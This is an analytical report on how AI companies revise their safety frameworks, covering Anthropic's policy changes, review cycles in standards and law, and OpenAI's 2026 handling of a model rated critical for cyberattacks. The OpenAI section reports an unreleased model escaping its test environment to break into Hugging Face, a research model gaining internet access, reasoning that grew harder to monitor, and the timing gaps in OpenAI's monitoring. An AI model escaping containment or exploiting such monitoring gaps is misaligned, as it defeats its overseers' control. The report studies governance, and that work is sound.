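Anthropic's announcement gives three interdependent reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only weak evidence to show other companies and governments. The political climate had turned against regulation, which made governments less likely to act on weak evidence. And some of the safeguards for the highest levels may be impossible for one company to provide without government help. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided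 that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and he defends the change more strongly than the company does. He argues that a public target works when it is ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic built strong classifiers against jailbreaks because its policy set such a target, even though the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He says the targets for the higher levels were too far out of reach to give staff much to work towards, and they put heavy pressure on the people assessing risk, who knew that declaring a threshold crossed could force the company to stop. He doesn't think this led them to make unreasonable judgements,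 but he felt the pressure himself.

He also doubts that a pause by one company would do much good. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and without clear evidence of danger the public might see it as a false alarm. He accepts that a pause could be right in some future situation but does not think anyone can define that situation well enough in advance to commit to pausing. He thinks no leading company would pause for long because of a policy like this, and that it is better to admit this early than to abandon the promise when it applies. He concedes that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

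Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They write that a company that cannot meet its own requirements can keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, because the escape clause would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also value the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that only staff can use.

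But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators, and they don't expect the same effect if Anthropic admits to high risk in a Risk Report. Other companies may also copy the loosening without the new reporting duties. They argue that if Anthropic really believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

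The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and replace its verbal thresholds with numerical ones. These recommendations conflict to some extent, since Anthropic found it could not specify precise thresholds for a pause well. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues instead that Anthropic's policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its products can do now, and that the company is only dropping a "veneer of safety". On that view, restoring the pause commitment would not fix much.

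The largest protest came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build the technology it warns about and says it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include Nobel and Turing prize winners, but also Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who promotes faster AI development (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic's policy should require, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust than of support for a pause.

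Anthropic announced version 3.0 and explained it at length, so "quietly" is the wrong word for that change. It is accurate for the wider escape clause of 2024, which was missing from the change log, and arguably for the footnote of May 2025.

Events since February have given both sides some support. In June, Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In July, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic wasn't campaigning for collective action. In November, the company paused releases of new advanced models though no rule required it, which suggests that the lost commitment was not the only thing that could make it stop. But pausing releases is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing training,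 and without a binding rule Anthropic can decide for itself when to resume.

### Can a revisable rule bind its author?

Behind the dispute is an argument that seems to show that voluntary commitments cannot work:

1. Companies write their rules before they understand the risks, tests and safeguards, so some of the rules will be badly specified.
2. Keeping a badly specified rule can do harm.
3. Companies must therefore be able to revise their rules.
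4. A rule binds a company only if it stops the company from doing something it wants to do.
5. A company that can revise a rule whenever it wants can revise it just before the rule would stop it.
6. Rules that companies can revise therefore do not bind them.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Anthropic could not measure the sixfold buffer it had promised in 2023, and its thresholds proved ambiguous. The second premise is true of some rules. For example, the 2023 policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment before the company used a better test. It is less clear that the pause commitment did harm. Karnofsky's evidence is his experience of pressure inside the company, which outsiders can't check, and one would expect some pressure from a rule with serious consequences.

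The weak point is the fifth premise, which assumes that revision is free. In practice it takes time, needs approval and can cost a company the trust of its staff and the public. Call this cost C, and call the gain from doing what the rule forbids B. The company will obey the rule as long as C is greater than B. If breaking a rule would save a week's delay worth $50 million and revising it would do $200 million of damage to the company's reputation, the rule holds. If the rule demands a two-year pause worth $20 billion, it doesn't. (These figures are invented.)

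This fits Anthropic's record fairly well. Anthropic met a demanding but manageable requirement to build classifiers, and gave up a commitment that might have delayed its development by years. This also suggests that voluntary rules are least reliable where the stakes are highest. Karnofsky cites the year of work behind version 3.0 as evidence that revision is not easy. But Anthropic produced version 2.2 in 44 days, so the effort seems to depend more on the length of the edit than on what it permits.

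Raising C is not always enough, because a company that finds revision too burdensome can interpret the rule generously instead. Anthropic's current policy leaves plenty of room for this with phrases like "strong argument" and "significantly more capable". The third premise requires only that someone be able to revise the rules, not that the company be able to do so alone, immediately and in either direction.

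### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to require outside approval. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto over any edit that loosens the policy, as it already has over Risk Reports that rely on a comparison with rivals. How much this would help depends on how independent the Trust is. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post from December 2025, describes the Trust and the board as weak, opaque and influenced by investors. Version 3.2 guaranteed the Trust regular briefings and let it request external reviews and approve the reviewers, but gave it no vote on the policy itself. An organisation with no ties to the company would be more independent, but few have the expertise. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations even for reviewing its Risk Reports.

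A notice period would be easier to introduce. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If it had needed to give 30 days' notice of version 2.2, the old insider rule would have stayed in force until June 13, 2025, three weeks after the company activated ASL-3. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay, or admit that it fell short. Notice also lets readers find unclear passages before a version takes effect. They spotted two in version 3.0 only after it was in force, and Anthropic fixed them five weeks later. A 30-day wait would matter little, since the time horizon grows only about 1.2-fold in that period at the current pace. A company should still be able to tighten a rule immediately.

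Publishing reasons is even easier, and Anthropic and OpenAI already do it for most changes. But a company can nearly always find a respectable reason, as Anthropic did for version 2.2. The reasons would be more useful if the change log also listed every model in testing or awaiting release that the old text would have treated differently. Leaving a model out would then make the log false, and staff could report that. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures, and the reviewer could check these entries.

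Companies could also make loosening harder than tightening. For example, the Responsible Scaling Officer could tighten a rule alone, but loosening one would require the Trust's approval and 30 days' notice, and the looser rule would not apply to models already in testing. Someone other than the person proposing an edit would have to decide whether it loosens the rules, since OpenAI listed its rival clause as a clarification. A rewrite like version 3.0, which loosens some rules and tightens others, would go through the harder procedure unless the company split it up. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would fit this system, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

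The main drawback is that companies may promise less to begin with. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable. To avoid this, a company could give an experimental rule an expiry date. It could then try a strict safeguard for a year and let it lapse if it proved useless, without having to argue for a loosening. The company would have to set the date when it adopted the rule, and renew the rule automatically if a model it covers was in testing when the year ran out.

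## Shared standards and laws with their own review periods

Most companies that use AI have no frontier safety framework. They buy a model from a developer and manage its risks with a shared standard, so their practices can be only as current as that standard and their own reviews. Developers of the most capable models now have legal deadlines for reviewing their frameworks.

### How an ISO standard changes

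The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets up a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, audits and reviews for controlling the AI it builds or uses. The standard suits organisations of any size and contains no capability thresholds or model tests.

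ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and the committee responsible can start a review sooner. The first review of ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore due by the end of 2028. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold in five years. This calculation shows why a standard on this cycle can't usefully name particular abilities or tests, though it isn't a forecast.

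A review only settles whether the standard needs revising. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), the committee then circulates drafts until it reaches consensus, meaning that no important interest still opposes the text on a substantial issue. The rules don't limit the number of drafts. After that, national standards bodies vote for 12 weeks, the committee's secretariat has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text, and the central office has up to 12 weeks to send it out. The final vote lasts six weeks, and publication takes up to six more. Together, the stages after consensus can take up to 52 weeks, and the time horizon grows tenfold in 52 weeks at the current pace. A committee can save several months by skipping the final vote if the first vote passes and the draft needs no technical changes.

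Committees can also publish two kinds of document more quickly. They can publish a Technical Specification on a subject that is still developing, after a single eight-week vote. If the market urgently needs guidance, they can publish a Publicly Available Specification, and may adopt a document that another organisation has already written. Neither kind may conflict with an existing international standard.

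The date on a standard's cover doesn't reliably show how old the text is. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the 2023 original. The Slovenian edition of the European standard, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), also has the same text.

Firms that follow ISO/IEC 42001 must also review their own practice. They assess AI risks "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". The standard requires internal audits and reviews by top management only at planned intervals. It sets no maximum interval, so a firm could plan a management review every three years and still meet the letter of the standard. Firms that want a certificate have less freedom in practice, because certification auditors normally visit every year.

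### NIST, the Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups AI risk management tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations decide how often to review their risk process. NIST expects to formally review the framework, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

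NIST can add to the framework faster than it can rewrite it. In July 2024, 18 months after releasing the framework, it published a profile for generative AI without having to revise the main document. The profile applies the framework to 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those edits are unrelated to changes in what models can do, so a new edition would not by itself show that the framework had caught up with AI.

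The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial on biology, publishes briefs and technical reports on subjects such as capability testing. Unlike ISO, it doesn't need national votes, so it can respond to a new problem much sooner. But the guidance is voluntary, and the Forum's members are the companies that will use it.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to keep their internal governance under continuous review and to explain publicly if their approach changed. The commitments set no interval for those reviews and no date for revisiting the commitments themselves. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but they have no comparable way to check whether it reviews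 its governance "continuously".

### The review periods that law now sets

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these larger developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". If they make a material modification, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification".

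The company must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The company must also explain in its framework how it takes national and international standards into account, which gives ISO and NIST documents some indirect legal weight.

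New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's yearly review and 30-day rule almost word for word. It is somewhat stricter about internal use, because the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

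The European rules are more detailed. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies can sign a code that sets out one way to meet them. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. These grounds include near misses and safeguards that are losing their effect. The company must also consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, and record any cases where it did not follow the framework.

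Signatories also write a Model Report on each model, and for their most capable models they must update it at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it is no riskier than a model already shown to be safe, or if they will release a more capable one within a month. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before the changed model goes on sale. A big improvement in testing methods can also require an update, even if the model hasn't changed. This rule deals with saturated tests more directly than any other described here.

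The table compares how often each source requires a company to review its own practice with how often someone reviews the source itself.

| Source | Status | Company's own review | Review of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Planned intervals of any length; risk assessments also on significant change | At least every 5 years |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Frequency chosen by the organisation | Formal review by 2028 |
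| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Continuous, no interval | None set |
| SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | At least yearly | Yearly state report on its definitions, first due by January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | At least yearly | Yearly state report with any recommended changes, from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Every 12 months or on a trigger; Model Reports every 6 months | At least every 2 years |

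What companies must disclose when they change a framework depends on the jurisdiction. In California and New York, they must publish the new text and their reasons for the change, but may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. In the EU, a company must write a changelog explaining how and why it changed the framework, and give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of approving it. The company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. None of these rules requires a marked-up copy showing each edit.

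The American deadline is also counted from the date of the change, so companies don't have to warn outsiders beforehand. If SB 53 had applied when Anthropic loosened its insider rule in May 2025, the company could have started relying on the new wording and published the edit and its justification three weeks later.

### Keeping the laws themselves current

Laws can go out of date just as the frameworks they govern can. The 10^26 figure is an example. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to build in 2026 would take only 0.5 × 10^26 in 2027, and the law would no longer cover it.

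California has made it fairly hard to fix such a problem quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced that power with a yearly report from the state's technology department, so any change to the definition now needs a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking powers for New York's financial regulator, which can add reporting duties without new legislation.

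The EU Code of Practice dates from July 2025, so its first review is due by July 2027. At the current pace, the time horizon grows 100-fold in two years. In the meantime, the AI Office can issue guidance, and it discusses how to apply the Code with a taskforce of signatories. The taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Companies must also consent to each revision. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories are invited to sign the updated text and may withdraw at any time.

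### What remains voluntary

A company that leaves the voluntary Code is still subject to the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2, 2026. The company would have to find another way to show that it complies, and could expect more requests for information.

Companies keep more freedom over the content of their frameworks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to explain how it sets capability thresholds, but neither law sets the thresholds itself or specifies what safeguards they should trigger. Both also require the developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but don't require it to hire any. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

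A company can also make stricter promises outside the legal document, as OpenAI can in its Preparedness Framework. None of these three sets of rules applies to a firm that only buys access to a model, and ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are optional for such a firm unless a customer, insurer or contract requires them.

### Slow rules with fast annexes

Standards bodies usually keep a standard from going out of date by splitting it. The main text sets out what an organisation must achieve and changes rarely, while annexes, profiles or guidance describe current methods and change often. NIST's generative AI profile works this way. ISO/IEC 42001 is less flexible because its list of reference controls is in an annex to the standard itself. ISO has to amend the standard to change the list, although firms may add their own controls.

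But general rules are harder to check. An auditor can use a calendar to check a rule such as "test every six months". "Test at planned intervals" requires only that the firm keep to its own plan, however poor. "Keep your tests state of the art" is the most demanding, but checking it takes judgement, so its value depends on whether the auditor knows the field about as well as the firm's own testers do.

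A firm can also claim to follow the main text and ignore the profile. A customer can prevent this by requiring both in its contract, which can also specify which editions apply. Under the convention standards bodies use, a reference with a date means only that edition, and a reference without one means the latest edition. A contract that cites "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" therefore stays with the 2023 text after a revision, while one that cites "ISO/IEC 42001" moves to the new text automatically. An undated reference keeps practice more current, but it commits the firm to rules that haven't been written yet. A sensible compromise is an undated reference with a transition period of, say, six months.

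### A firm whose supplier keeps changing the model

Suppose an insurance firm uses an AI model bought from a supplier to read customers' letters, draft replies and decide which claims need a member of staff. The firm follows ISO/IEC 42001 and holds its management review every January 15. The supplier replaces the underlying model on March 10, July 1 and October 20.

If the firm relied on the yearly review alone, the March model would handle letters for 113 days and the July model for 111 days, and both would be out of use before the managers met. In January they would review only the October model, after 87 days of use. Even a review every six months, on July 15 and January 15, would miss the March model.

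The firm can group its checks by what could make each one out of date. Holding the whole management review every time it replaces the model would waste the managers' time, since most of what they discuss has nothing to do with the model.

| Check | At each replacement | Can wait for the yearly cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Compare old and new models on saved letters | Yes, before the switch | No |
| Confirm that filters, logs and handovers to staff work | Yes, before and just after the switch | No |
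| Read the developer's report and list new abilities | Yes | No |
| Risk and impact assessments | Short update; full version if a test gets worse or the system can do something new | Full version if nothing important has changed |
| AI policy, staff roles and general training | Only if the system's use changes | Yes |
| Internal audit | No | Yes, including whether the replacement checks took place |
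| Management review | Only if a check fails or the use goes beyond what managers approved | Yes |

For the comparison, the firm keeps 300 past letters for which staff have recorded the right decision. Forty of them mention an injury and must go to a person. The firm decides in advance that a model may miss no more than two of these. In July, the new model gets 279 of the 300 decisions right, up from 264 for the old one, but it misses six injury letters, while the old one missed one. The new model fails the test despite its higher total. Until the problem is fixed, the firm either stays on the old model or uses the new one and sends every letter that might involve an injury to staff.

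In October, the new model passes the comparison, but it can also operate other software, and the supplier offers to let it issue payments. The firm can switch models immediately if it keeps payments turned off. Before turning them on, it needs full risk and impact assessments, and the responsible managers must accept the remaining risk. The standard requires this approval in any case, and the managers can give it before January.

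All this depends on knowing when the model changes. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to make sure that outside services relevant to its AI system are under control, so the firm has good grounds to ask its supplier for 30 days' notice of changes, a fixed model version, and a period when the old and new versions are both available. If the supplier refuses, the firm can run 50 of the saved letters every week and investigate any sudden change in the results. The standard has a small gap, because firms must redo their risk assessment when a significant change is proposed or occurs, but must redo the impact assessment, which covers harm to individuals and society, only when a change is "proposed to occur". Taken literally, this wording requires only a new risk assessment after an unannounced model change, but the firm should redo both.

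### Whether legal minimums keep practice current

A legal requirement to review frameworks every year would have made little difference to how often the leading companies revised them. Only two of the ten completed intervals in the earlier table of revision dates were longer than a year, OpenAI's first and Anthropic's first. In both cases the law would have required a review, but not necessarily a new version. OpenAI's voluntary framework was 490 days old when the company announced its latest rewrite, but the legal deadline applies to OpenAI's other document.

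Legal minimums make more difference to companies that had promised little, such as the three that had no written testing schedule in March 2025. Any such company large enough to be covered by SB 53 must now review its framework every year, explain important changes and state what would make it update the framework. It also can't quietly abandon this process when competition gets tougher, as it could with a voluntary promise.

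Some evidence supports the worry that companies will do only the minimum. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to meet the EU Code and SB 53, but METR wrote that it did not believe the template is state of the art or that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". In its legal framework, OpenAI also interprets one of the Code's exceptions generously. The Code lets a company skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities "have not changed", while OpenAI will skip it if they have not "materially changed".

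Penalties may add to the problem. New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. The fines are also small for firms of this size. In the earlier invented example, a week's delay cost $50 million, so a $3 million penalty would hardly affect the decision unless the damage to the company's reputation were much greater.

The EU Code has the best way of keeping standards current between reviews, at least on paper. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a minimum standard of practice, but that minimum can rise. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. When one company shows that a better test or safeguard works, the others may have to catch up well before the Code's next review.

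But the Code defines best practice partly by what developers accept. If the leading companies all dropped a burdensome practice around the same time, they could argue that it was no longer part of the standard. The AI Office would then need enough expertise to judge them by what research shows is possible, not only by what their competitors do.

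## A worked case: OpenAI's framework and the critical cyber threshold in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. It released the model four weeks later, and it published enough dates to show how it spent that time.

### What the framework required from April 2025

The framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target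 when given only a general goal.

OpenAI set standards for High capability that covered security, misuse and protection against a misaligned model, and gave examples of suitable safeguards in an appendix. For Critical cyber capability, the only requirement was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This is a sensible default, because the company bears the consequences if it is unprepared. But a Critical standard only has to meet the general requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether it meets that requirement, so it can end a halt as soon as it judges the standard good enough.

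OpenAI had also foreseen that a model rated High, acting on its own for long periods, might get around isolation and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control of every other risk. Yet at that level it required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, and a test of an unreleased model would not clearly count as that.

### The warning of December 2025

Eight months later, OpenAI had clear evidence that its models' cyber capabilities were rising fast. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which OpenAI published on December 10, reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach High.

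The announcement doesn't mention Critical, but it describes High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Critical differs from this mainly in requiring a model to break into more systems with less help. The best model already scores 76% on the test, which leaves little room to measure progress towards the next level.

December would therefore have been a good time to write the missing Critical standard. OpenAI then had 239 days before it concluded that it might need one. The company could have used this warning time, although the delay wasn't yet a lag in the sense used earlier, because the dangerous ability may not have existed. OpenAI may have done some of the work privately, but by its own account it defined its stronger security requirements for research only after something had gone wrong.

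### The Hugging Face incident

By the end of July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model (not Astra) had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI was not monitoring it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest, which was staff use of its frontier models and those models' main runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

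Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time of the incident and believed they would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI had already developed the safeguards it needed but had protected its own research less well than its customers' use of models, much as Anthropic had left its contractors' platforms without filters.

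Once OpenAI knew, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

### August: the pause and the planned rewrite

In the first week of August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI was testing Astra in the same few days, and on the night of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

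The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it. It also told the White House that it would delay the release.

These steps were narrower than the halt described in the framework. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra because that work already met the new requirements. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model had reached Critical, and that it had now specified the controls the framework called for. But neither of its August announcements sets out a standard for controls at the Critical level, so outsiders can't tell whether the new controls met such a standard or were only better than the previous ones.

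On August 18, OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

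The company also described its new monitoring, in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

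A serious breach could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it, if both steps take their full time. The half-hour target also excludes any time before detection. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored, so a test that needs 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. Monitoring therefore uses much less than a fifth of the company's total computing power.

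OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring these safeguards together, while Axios used the stronger word "rewriting". The description of the text as mostly from 2023 is more accurate for its basic approach than for its wording, which OpenAI had revised in April 2025. OpenAI had designed the framework mainly to decide which models were safe to release, but by August the company's most urgent problems were in training and testing.

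### The dispute over the preparedness team

The day before OpenAI announced the rewrite, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biology and cyberattacks, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

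An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin acknowledged publishing the first account without asking OpenAI for comment.

OpenAI divided responsibility by subject, but people disagree about whether a single team still brings the subjects together. The change doesn't seem to have slowed the assessment of Astra, which reached its first conclusion about a week after the reported date. It could matter more for the rewrite, because someone has to settle rules that apply to every subject. The Safety Advisory Group is the obvious candidate, since it oversees the framework and approves the descriptions of each threat.

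### September: the designation and the release

In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI reported that because of further tests, it believed the model met the Critical threshold. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), expert testers had seen the model find unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and build working exploits for them.

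OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The company had trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI also limited access to the strongest cyber abilities, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate defensive work.

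The same tests revealed a problem with one of the safeguards. InfoQ reports that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor, and the monitors OpenAI had announced on August 7 read that reasoning. The system OpenAI described on August 18 also examines the model's internal activity and tool use, so it doesn't depend on written reasoning alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 28 pages on monitorability but less than one on Astra's deployment inside the company.

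On September 20, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The controls introduced over the summer had evidently left some gaps.

During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training, which cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal. The guidelines place the review much earlier than the release decision, but they were not yet the new framework, as OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify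 these practices".

### What has governed decisions since

OpenAI's account of November 18 describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model needs a review before each move to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That last step is very short compared with the hour that detection and human judgement could take under the August rules. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that work stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

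OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December. The safety publications it listed from October 7 to November 9 include an updated Model Spec (its document on how models should behave) and a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. The November 18 account describes current practice and does not replace the framework.

The April 2025 edition of the *Preparedness Framework* therefore still seems to be in force, and on December 5 it was 599 days old. OpenAI says that this edition and the *Frontier Governance Framework* together describe its practices. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a far higher bar than the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets.

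OpenAI has described its newest practices in a series of announcements rather than in either edition of the framework. It can publish announcements much faster than a framework, but they lack the framework's change log and the named person who must approve changes. OpenAI could stop monitoring a certain kind of test next spring without amending any rule in the 2025 text.

Outsiders recently gained a limited way to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

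### How long each step took

The table sorts the delays into recognition, decision and implementation lag. Several of them overlap, so the days don't add up to a total.

| Step | From | To | Days | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that Astra might be Critical | Unknown | August 6 | At least a few | Recognition |
| Restricting work on Astra | August 6 | August 7 | 1 | Decision |
| Confirming that Astra was Critical | August 6 | September 1 | 26 | Recognition |
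| Preparing safeguards for release | August 7 | September 3 | 27 | Implementation |
| Extending monitoring after the Hugging Face incident | By the end of July | August 18 | Several weeks | Implementation |
| Announcing that the framework would change | August 6 | August 18 | 12 | Decision |
| Publishing guidelines on safety cases | August 18 | September 28 | 41 | Implementation |
| Publishing the new framework | August 18 | Not by December 5 | 109 so far | Implementation |

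The first row is the hardest to fill in. OpenAI gave the night it reached its conclusion, but not the date of the last test that had put Astra below Critical. Without that date, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra had gained the ability days or months earlier.

The 26 days it took to confirm the model's level did little harm, because OpenAI restricted work on the model as soon as it had doubts. Waiting for proof would have added those days to the decision lag. The longest delay is in updating the framework's text. Enough time has passed since OpenAI announced the rewrite for the time horizon of the best models to double again at the current pace.

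### Whether the threshold worked

The case for the framework is that its threshold worked. OpenAI had described a dangerous ability in advance, tested for it, and slowed its own model within a day of finding that the model might have it. The company accepted expensive delays while its competitors were releasing models. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

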